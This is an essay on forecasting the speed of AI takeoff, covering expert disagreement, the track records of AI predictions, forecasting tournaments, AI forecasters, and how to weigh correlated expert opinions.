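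In an interview on 6 October, covered in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton thought that governments might have only a year or two left to prepare. He also described testing a 30-year-old idea of his for an algorithm. Working with GPT, he had an experimental design, working code and results within minutes, when one round would previously have taken a week. This is direct experience of AI speeding up research, and few people are better able to judge whether the results were any good. But Hinton had chosen the question and interpreted the answer himself. In November, the journalist Shivaune Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that Hinton and Paul Christiano had both warned an audience in Toronto that the time left to make AI safe was shrinking fast.

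The Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that Hinton and Bengio both think superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it has reason to quote the shorter end of a researcher's range of estimates.

LeCun called an abrupt takeoff "utterly impossible" in a 2023 exchange that readers of *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* discussed at length. One reader, who put the chance of a takeoff lasting only months above 10 percent, objected that the phrase was too strong even for the most extreme version. LeCun's view has hardly changed since. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown that researchers might at best be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).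 He reasoned that in 70 years of AI "it's always been much harder than we thought". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, found him just as firm in October.

The founders of reinforcement learning don't all agree either. Richard Sutton, who developed much of the field with Barto and shared the 2024 Turing Award with him, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a dead end because they don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Like much of what LeCun says, this is a claim about which route leads to human-level AI, and it doesn't imply that progress would be slow once somebody found the right one.

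### The same experience, opposite intuitions

LeCun's main evidence comes from the physical world. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, he points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of driving still can't learn to drive by imitation. He concludes that they lack a world model, meaning the ability to predict the results of a given action.

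Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI automates, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. They cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. An AI that can't drive could therefore still set off an explosion in software. LeCun could reply that planning a research programme also requires predicting the consequences of actions, and that the remaining 74 percent may be the part that needs a world model. His having invented a kind of neural network in the 1980s doesn't settle this disagreement, but data from the companies will help to.

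The same applies on the other side. Olson calls Hinton's participation in the paper noteworthy because he is widely credited with laying the intellectual foundations of the AI boom. But the paper's case for acceleration rests largely on other people's estimates of the returns parameter from data on AI progress. Readers can examine these estimates directly, and Hinton's participation doesn't make them any less uncertain.

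The three Turing Award winners are informative as a group because they shared the experience that was supposed to have trained their intuitions. They backed the same idea, faced the same doubts and saw the same abrupt success. Fire commanders with such similar histories would mostly agree about a fire. But Hinton and Bengio now take an imminent intelligence explosion seriously, while LeCun ruled out an abrupt takeoff. One side may have learned something real, but an outsider can't tell which from their shared history.

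Financial interests don't explain the split very well. LeCun's new company has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models, so he gains if people believe these models will stall. But he was already making the same argument when he worked for Meta, which was building such models.

### What one correct bet shows

The founders' early faith in neural networks is still impressive, and it ought to count for something. How much depends on how many people made similar bets and lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers each stake a career on an unfashionable idea. Twenty of them have real foresight and a 20 percent chance of being right, while the other 980 have a 1 percent chance. On average, four researchers with foresight will succeed and so will about ten without it. The probability that a successful researcher has foresight is then

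4 ÷ (4 + 9.8) ≈ 0.29

This probability is far higher than the 2 percent for the group as a whole, so success is evidence of foresight, but luck is still the more likely explanation. A second, independent success of the same kind would raise the probability of foresight to 89 percent.

Few inventors have a second major success. The founders of deep learning have made many contributions, but nearly all of these depend on the single bet that large neural networks would learn well from data. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun made that bet together, so it counts as one success rather than three. Researchers who spent the same decades on methods that failed might have been just as thoughtful, but people rarely ask them about takeoff.

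LeCun made something close to a second bet, and he was right about the principle but not about where it would work first. He argued for years that AI should learn by predicting missing parts of its data, without people labelling the examples, and today's language models learn this way. But he had worked for at least ten years on predicting video, which he thought would teach a system how the world works. Video turned out to be much harder than text, and he was surprised that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text.

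The founders have been least accurate about pace, which is what predicting takeoff speed requires them to judge. Hinton thought until 2023 that AI would need another 30 to 50 years to surpass people. He now thinks a year or two may remain to prepare, which would have astonished him then. LeCun was struck by how quickly companies took up deep learning. Both had been right for decades about what would eventually work, but their own invention advanced and spread faster than they expected.

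### Legg's forecast for 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, is an apparent exception. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on a personal blog that his prediction for human-level AI was again unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. For the kind of distribution Legg used, the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent lies between these two. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, Legg still gave about a 50 percent chance by 2028.

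Few people have predicted a date for human-level AI so early and changed it so little, and Legg's date no longer looks eccentric. If AI reaches human level by 2028, he will deserve credit, but less than if few others had named a date, because with so many predictions some will be nearly right whatever happens. I. J. Good, for example, thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Legg was also involved in the outcome, since DeepMind has spent sixteen years trying to build what he predicted.

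In the 2023 interview, though, Legg traced his forecast to about 2001, when he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and became convinced that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades. Learning methods that could use both would then become very valuable. He formed this view long before DeepMind had built anything. If the forecast proved right, it would therefore be better evidence for extrapolating trends in computing, which anyone could have done, than for an inventor's feel for the technology.

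If human-level AI does arrive in 2028, Legg will have been right about when it arrives, which is a separate question from how fast it improves afterward. Arrival in 2028 is equally compatible with an intelligence explosion in 2029 and with software that takes longer to double in efficiency each time. Legg may have been able to estimate from the growth of computing power roughly when there would be enough hardware to match a person, but he couldn't have used it to estimate how much harder each software improvement would be to find once AI was doing the research.

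## Track records of AI forecasts

Legg made his forecast fifteen years ago, its date is only now getting close, and it will produce only one result. Someone who answers dozens of questions with deadlines builds a track record much sooner. A good enough record could show skill even when nobody can check the two conditions for skilled intuition, because those conditions only explain how people acquire it. A chess player who keeps winning must be good at chess, however they trained. But skill in one area may not carry over to another, so a forecasting record is good evidence of skill at forecasting takeoff only if its questions resemble questions about takeoff.

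### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to the 1950s. They expected the predictions to be poor because most predictors would get no feedback, and people's tolerance of some errors was the only feature on Shanteau's list that clearly favoured the task.

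Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the person had given a range. The paper then compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Thirty-four percent of the expert predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, as did 39 percent of the non-expert predictions. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of laypeople.

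This comparison of expert and lay predictions could not measure accuracy, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012 and nobody knew when it would arrive. The only predictions that could be checked were those whose dates had passed, and all of them were wrong. Laypeople might also give the same dates as experts because they have listened to experts. A prediction of 16 to 25 years made in 2012 points to 2028–2037, which no longer looks unreasonable. But someone who had said every year since 1950 that human-level AI was twenty years away would have been wrong for decades and might then be right without having learned anything.

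The comparison also rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction instead. The label "expert authority", given to 62 predictions, seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own unexplained judgement and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave a model or an argument were counted as "non-experts". Five people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups, so the paper was partly comparing people with themselves.

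Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions into four groups, separating those by people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from those by other AI researchers.

| Group | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
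| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts do differ, although the data are sparse. The difference doesn't show that AGI researchers knew more, because people who think human-level AI is near have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that choosing people from such optimistic groups moves the median prediction about two decades earlier. AGI researchers' dates now look better than those of people who expected to wait 75 years, but any enthusiast's dates would also look better, regardless of expertise.

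Two parts of the paper survive the correction. The argument from Shanteau's list never depended on the spreadsheet. The fifty-year gaps also remain, so many individual dates must be badly wrong, although AI Impacts notes that the predictions could still be informative when combined. Armstrong and Sotala also advised experts to break the problem into parts and make interim predictions that other people could check, and others have since followed this advice.

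### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a track record of AI forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part between June and October 2022. The institute, whose president is Tetlock, rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

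By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about how well AI would do on mathematics problems (MATH), multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

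| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists were less surprised than the superforecasters by all four results, though even they had given each one less than a 50% chance. If the results were independent, they would favour the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). But language models improved faster than expected, and anyone who missed that would probably have got all four questions wrong. Counted as a single surprise, the results favour the specialists by only about 3 to 1.

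The specialists did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. AI specialists may therefore owe some of their lead to enthusiasm for their own subject.

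Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and an abrupt takeoff would not fit either description.

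The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run judgement to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The tournament could have missed a modest relationship, since only a few of the resolved questions were about AI and the participants didn't differ much in skill.

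Participants also forecast some quantities that affect takeoff speed directly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with Epoch AI's estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Superforecasters' answers implied that algorithms would become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, and experts' answers implied 1.4 to 1.7 times. Epoch AI's range was 1.6 to 4.5 times. Tadepalli's more recent estimate of about 2.5 is above both groups' ranges. In the growth model, faster efficiency progress from the same research effort means a higher returns parameter, so someone who used the tournament's figures for algorithmic progress would probably have been too confident that self-improvement would fade.

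### Choosing which trend to extend

Trend extrapolation did so well in the tournament that forecasters might do better to extend the trend and ignore their own judgement. But AI has had more than one trend, so they would have to choose which one to extend.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, alongside a sample of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's April 2026 forecasts for METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5.

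The table shows which trend these forecasts matched. It extends the 1.5-hour horizon over the 255 days from the survey's opening to the end of the year, at three growth rates that METR has estimated. It assumes that horizons at 80 percent success grow as fast as those at 50 percent.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 3.7 hours |
| 131 days (from 2023) | 5.8 hours |
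| 110 days (November 2026 estimate) | 7.5 hours |

The panel's median forecasts were close to what the slowest rate implied. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The panel's longer forecasts implied a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, so this forecast implied a doubling time of at least two and a half years, compared with about half a year on the slowest measured trend. This calculation combines two medians, which may have come from different experts.

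Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, predicted about six hours by the end of the year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that his earlier forecasts were too slow because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also expected a test score that rose from 2 to 4 percent to keep gaining two points at a time, for example from 10 to 12 percent, when steady progress is more likely to double it again. He learned from feedback in less than a year, correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

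Other panelists made similar errors. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

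The largest misses were in mathematics. Armstrong and Sotala had warned that new insights, such as solutions to famous unsolved problems, are much harder to predict than results that need only money and hard work. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven problems.

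Todd ranks the leaders of AI companies first overall, AI experts second and superforecasters third. The company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took between six and eighteen. However, the questions that already have answers make slow forecasts look worse than they are. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain score in 2030, the only error we can detect in 2026 is that the forecast was too slow. Forecasters did better on AI's effects in the wider world. Most correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high.

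The panelists have revised their views only slightly. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average had risen by 0.20 points in nine months and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Either they learned little about 2040 from AI's progress over those months, or they were slow to update their ratings.

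Later surveys asked what would follow if AI progressed rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines rapid progress as AI that can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 in that scenario, compared with 2 percent if progress was slow.

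The summer survey is more relevant to takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, even in the rapid scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5 percent in 2050 and gave a 10 percent chance of growth of at least 10 percent. Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires about 19 percent a year, so the typical panelist apparently doesn't expect that much growth even twenty years after machines match the best people. They might think that takeoff will stall or that it will hardly affect the economy. The short-term forecasts on which these experts have been proved right or wrong haven't tested either belief.

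### What evidence would change forecasters' minds

In the pilot study of AI acceleration that METR ran with the institute, eight AI experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress meant growth in "effective compute", which counts both larger computers and better algorithms. If a new model is as good as an old one would have been with 100 times the computing power, effective compute has grown 100-fold.

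The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. Both groups then considered several results that might arrive earlier.

The two groups' forecasts were closest when they imagined AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' was 18 percent. Nearly all the change came from the superforecasters. The experts' median may have changed little because they already expected AI to do this well, but the median of eight people can also stay about the same when several of them change their forecasts considerably.

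Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a person about a day, would have done little to change either group's views or settle their disagreement, because many participants already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. The groups disagreed more when asked to suppose that the panel had concluded AI could replace human researchers. They may have had different views of how much replacing researchers would accelerate progress, or some superforecasters may not have trusted the panel.

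The groups disagreed even more about what would follow. The study asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events anyway.

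These medians are fragile because there were so few participants, and on several questions individual answers differed by factors of hundreds or thousands. The experts were also not typical AI researchers. All had experience forecasting AI trends, but only one had a doctorate in computer science. Some participants also seemed to interpret "threefold acceleration" differently from the organisers.

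Still, the main question has a deadline of the end of 2028. The two-year period has to begin by the end of 2026, so the answer may depend on changes already under way. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October, but that is less than threefold and based on a different measure. A threefold acceleration would favour the experts' median over the superforecasters' by a factor of 2.5, while its absence would favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.15.

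### From short questions to takeoff

People with different views of takeoff can be good at short-term questions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups did about equally well. Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree less about how fast test scores will rise than about what the scores mean. Erdil could predict every score correctly and still expect human-level AI to be decades away, so their accuracy on such questions can't show which of them is right about takeoff.

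Skill at one kind of AI question may not extend to other questions about AI over the same years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 description of the years to 2026. Most of the technical forecasts held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering. Kokotajlo was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he predicted, for example, a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and others published in 2025, shows the same pattern. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

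Nardo explains that the technical forecasts came largely from extending straight lines on graphs, which doesn't work for politics. Takeoff speed will depend partly on politics, because a government could halt a training run or build power stations to supply it. It will also depend on whether those trends continue once AI does the research, and the people who extended them successfully have had no practice predicting that.

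Scoring rules create a further difficulty when the important event is rare. Suppose two forecasters state each year the chance that an abrupt takeoff will begin that year. The cautious one always says 2 percent and the worried one always says 20 percent. Takeoff begins in the tenth year. Two common rules assign each forecast a penalty, and a lower total is better. The squared penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if takeoff begins and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what happened.

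| Total penalty | Cautious forecaster | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, after nine years | 0.004 | 0.36 |
| Squared, after ten years | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic, after nine years | 0.18 | 2.01 |
| Logarithmic, after ten years | 4.09 | 3.62 |

For nine years, the cautious forecaster has by far the better record under both the squared and the logarithmic penalty. Once takeoff begins, the cautious forecaster still scores slightly better under the squared penalty, but the worried forecaster scores better under the logarithmic one. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily the rule penalises a large surprise. People need to know whom to trust before takeoff, when the forecaster with the better record is the one who would leave them less prepared.

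Nine years without takeoff are fairly weak evidence about which forecaster understands it, because someone who had never thought about AI could have matched the cautious forecaster's record by always expecting nothing to happen. This doesn't vindicate everyone who keeps wrongly predicting a dramatic event. If takeoff never came, the cautious forecaster would deserve the better score.

### AI forecasters

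AI systems can now answer forecasting questions about as accurately as superforecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasters from 50, for someone who gives every event a 50% chance, to 100, for someone who is always certain and always right. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI system and an average of 62.8 for ordinary people. The best AI system's score is therefore still closer to that of someone who gives every event a 50% chance than to a perfect score.

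The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the ForecastBench test. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that the test draws some questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and others from prediction platforms, where they often concern one-off events. A system built by Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on the platform questions, which depend less on looking up data.

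Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* notes that the human scores come from superforecasters who worked largely alone in 2024, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. The company also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. In an earlier test, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

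A live contest avoids the first problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. Chance could easily explain that gap, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

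Superforecasters had not expected AI to beat the superforecaster baseline so soon. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median forecast was 2028, while the median expert forecast was 2030.

AI forecasters have a large advantage over people in how much feedback they can learn from. A person may see a few hundred questions resolve in a year, while developers can train an AI on many thousands of past ones, as Wen and colleagues did with research ideas. If feedback were all that human forecasters lacked, AI might soon be far ahead of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers the possibility that AI will instead level off near the best people because world events are only partly predictable. The validity of the environment would then be the limit, and more practice wouldn't help anyone much.

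AI systems, like human forecasters, seem to be worse at predicting AI progress than other subjects. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year, shortly before OpenAI published its solution to one. Systems that learn from the past or from human forecasters will tend to repeat their errors when progress speeds up. Developers could correct for a steady bias by shifting every forecast about AI towards faster progress, but the correction would fail if progress then slowed.

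Many questions about takeoff are also conditional, such as how fast AI will improve if it automates research by a certain date. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in the institute's tests about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

Even a correct conditional forecast can be misleading. Suppose AI automates research by 2028 and progress is then extremely fast. Automation may have caused the speed, or AI may have turned out to be easy to improve, which would explain both the early date and the fast progress. Someone who wants to know whether delaying automation would slow takeoff needs to separate these explanations. That would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if automation had come later, which nobody can observe.

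The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this by having AI systems forecast the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game as often as they like, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. An AI could practise on thousands of simulated takeoffs in the same way, but whoever wrote the simulation would first have to decide how quickly the returns to research diminish.

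## How to weigh people who are expert in only part of the question

Engineers can judge experiments, theorists can judge inferences, and forecasters can judge near-term trends. A view on takeoff speed depends on all of these, and also on matters that nobody has had practice in judging, so a legislator or investor who needs one can't simply defer to a single expert.

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Experts easily overreach on such questions because they each know a good deal that is relevant and may not notice what they are missing. Overreach is more blatant when experts leave their own field altogether. The chemist Linus Pauling, winner of two Nobel Prizes, insisted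 that huge doses of vitamin C could treat diseases, and accused medical researchers of fraud when their studies found otherwise. Ballantyne accepts that experts may investigate questions outside their field, but thinks they shouldn't hold confident opinions about them.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five things to look at: each expert's arguments, credentials, interests, and past record, and how many other experts agree with each.

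Novices often can't check an expert's premises, but they can watch experts debate. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, since people can rehearse them. Comparing rebuttals rarely separates the leading theorists of takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky, for instance, each had an answer to nearly everything the other wrote. Their arguments are more useful for working out what follows from an assumption than for deciding which assumption to accept.

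Credentials show that established authorities consider someone competent in a field's methods. No authority can certify competence at predicting takeoff. Hinton and LeCun share a Turing Award, so the award is no reason to trust one over the other on that question. A credential is more useful for part of the question. Training in the economics of innovation, for example, is a reason to trust someone's method of estimating the returns parameter.

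Interests can bias people even when they are sincere. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, but a gap this large is a reason for caution. In the takeoff debate, almost everyone has something to gain or lose. AI company staff may own shares, campaigners raise money from people who are worried, and academics may fear ridicule. Goldman thinks a bias is especially hard for novices to detect when a whole field shares it, because colleagues will vouch for one another. An interest is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

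Goldman thinks a past record may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, novices can infer skill without learning any astronomy. They can check forecasts of time horizons the same way within months, but they can't check a forecast of takeoff speed until takeoff is well under way, which is too late to help them choose an adviser.

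*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later criticism of Goldman's approach, questions whether novices reliably reach better justified judgements by assessing the experts. That pessimism seems right for takeoff as a whole, where the best kind of evidence, a track record, is missing. It is too strong for the parts of the question where experts have track records.

### How far an opinion should move a belief

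Once an outsider has some idea of an adviser's skill, probability theory determines how much weight the adviser's opinion deserves. An opinion supports a claim only to the extent that its holder would have said otherwise if the claim were false. In odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of a yes if the claim is true ÷ chance of a yes if it is false)

Suppose an outsider gives an abrupt takeoff a 20 percent chance, which is odds of 0.25. An adviser then says that takeoff will be abrupt. The adviser would say this 60 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false, so the odds are multiplied by 60/40, or 1.5. They rise to 0.375, which is a chance of about 27 percent. The table compares this adviser with three others.

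| Adviser | Yes if true | Yes if false | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Slightly skilled | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Enthusiast | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Unskilled | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

An enthusiast nearly always says yes, so their yes is almost no evidence, but their no is stronger evidence than a no from a slightly skilled adviser. Similarly, Hinton's warnings in 2023 were more informative than the same warnings from someone who had been giving them for decades.

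The belief stays at 20 percent whatever the unskilled adviser says. Learning that a confident person has no skill is therefore a reason to ignore their opinion and rely on the other evidence, but not a reason to move towards the opposite view.

Nobody can measure these percentages for takeoff, since that would require many takeoffs. An outsider has to guess them from an adviser's record on related questions. If the adviser has no such record, the guess should stay close to even.

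### Counting opinions with shared sources

A second slightly skilled adviser who independently says yes would raise the belief from 27 to 36 percent. But if the second adviser only repeats the first, the belief should stay at 27 percent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a follower who agrees only some of the time adds nothing if the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. People add evidence only if they reach the conclusion independently, or at least examine the guru's reasons critically enough that they might have rejected them.

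Most experts are somewhere between independent witnesses and followers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose *n* people make numerical estimates, their errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error, as a fraction of one person's, is

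(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

For *m* independent people the fraction is 1 ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 25 people and ρ = 0.5, *m* is 25 ÷ 13, or about 2. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is exactly 2. An outsider who heard 25 slightly skilled advisers say yes and treated them as independent would go from 20 percent to more than 99.9 percent. Treating them as two people gives 36 percent. (The formula applies to numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no opinions.)

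Correlations of this size are common. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages it would sell each year. The average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60, which would make the 13 worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Studies in medicine, economic modelling and sports forecasting have found correlations from 0.76 to 0.97. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because they are correlations between forecasts, not between errors, and accurate forecasters also agree with one another.

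Nobody has measured the correlation for takeoff forecasts, but shared sources are easy to find. In their September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues base their main calculation on one set of estimates, by Ho and Whitfill. A mistake in those estimates would affect all 22 authors at once, even though they come from AI companies, universities and policy institutes.

An outsider seeking another opinion should therefore consider how a person formed it as well as how much they know. Hogarth, the psychologist who described wicked environments, showed that adding someone with different sources of information can improve a group's average estimate more than adding the best remaining individual. A chip engineer or an economist of innovation may improve a panel of machine learning researchers more than another machine learning researcher would.

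### One takeoff claim, part by part

One claim about AI takeoff is that by the end of 2031, AI software will be improving ten times as fast as it is now. The table divides one route to that outcome into steps, and each range assumes that the steps above it have happened. The ranges are illustrative, and other readers of the same evidence might choose different ones.

| Step | Who can best judge it | Probability |
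|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research by the end of 2028 | People with good records on AI trends, using company data | 50–80% |
| The returns parameter is then above 1 | Economists who estimate it from data | 50–80% |
| A shortage of computing power does not prevent acceleration | Nobody | 10–90% |
| Acceleration continues until progress is ten times as fast | Nobody | 10–90% |

The range for automation comes from people who have followed AI closely and corrected their forecasts when they were wrong. The AI Futures Project's modellers expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace every human researcher, while Mowshowitz puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%. The range covers one more year, and it shouldn't be much narrower because these forecasters all relied on the same METR assessment.

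Most estimates of the returns parameter are above 1, but their ranges often extend below it. Chan and colleagues explain that these estimates could be too high, because computing power grew quickly in the years they cover, and some of the gains credited to better software may have needed the extra chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. An economist can tell whether each problem raises or lowers the estimate, but not by how much.

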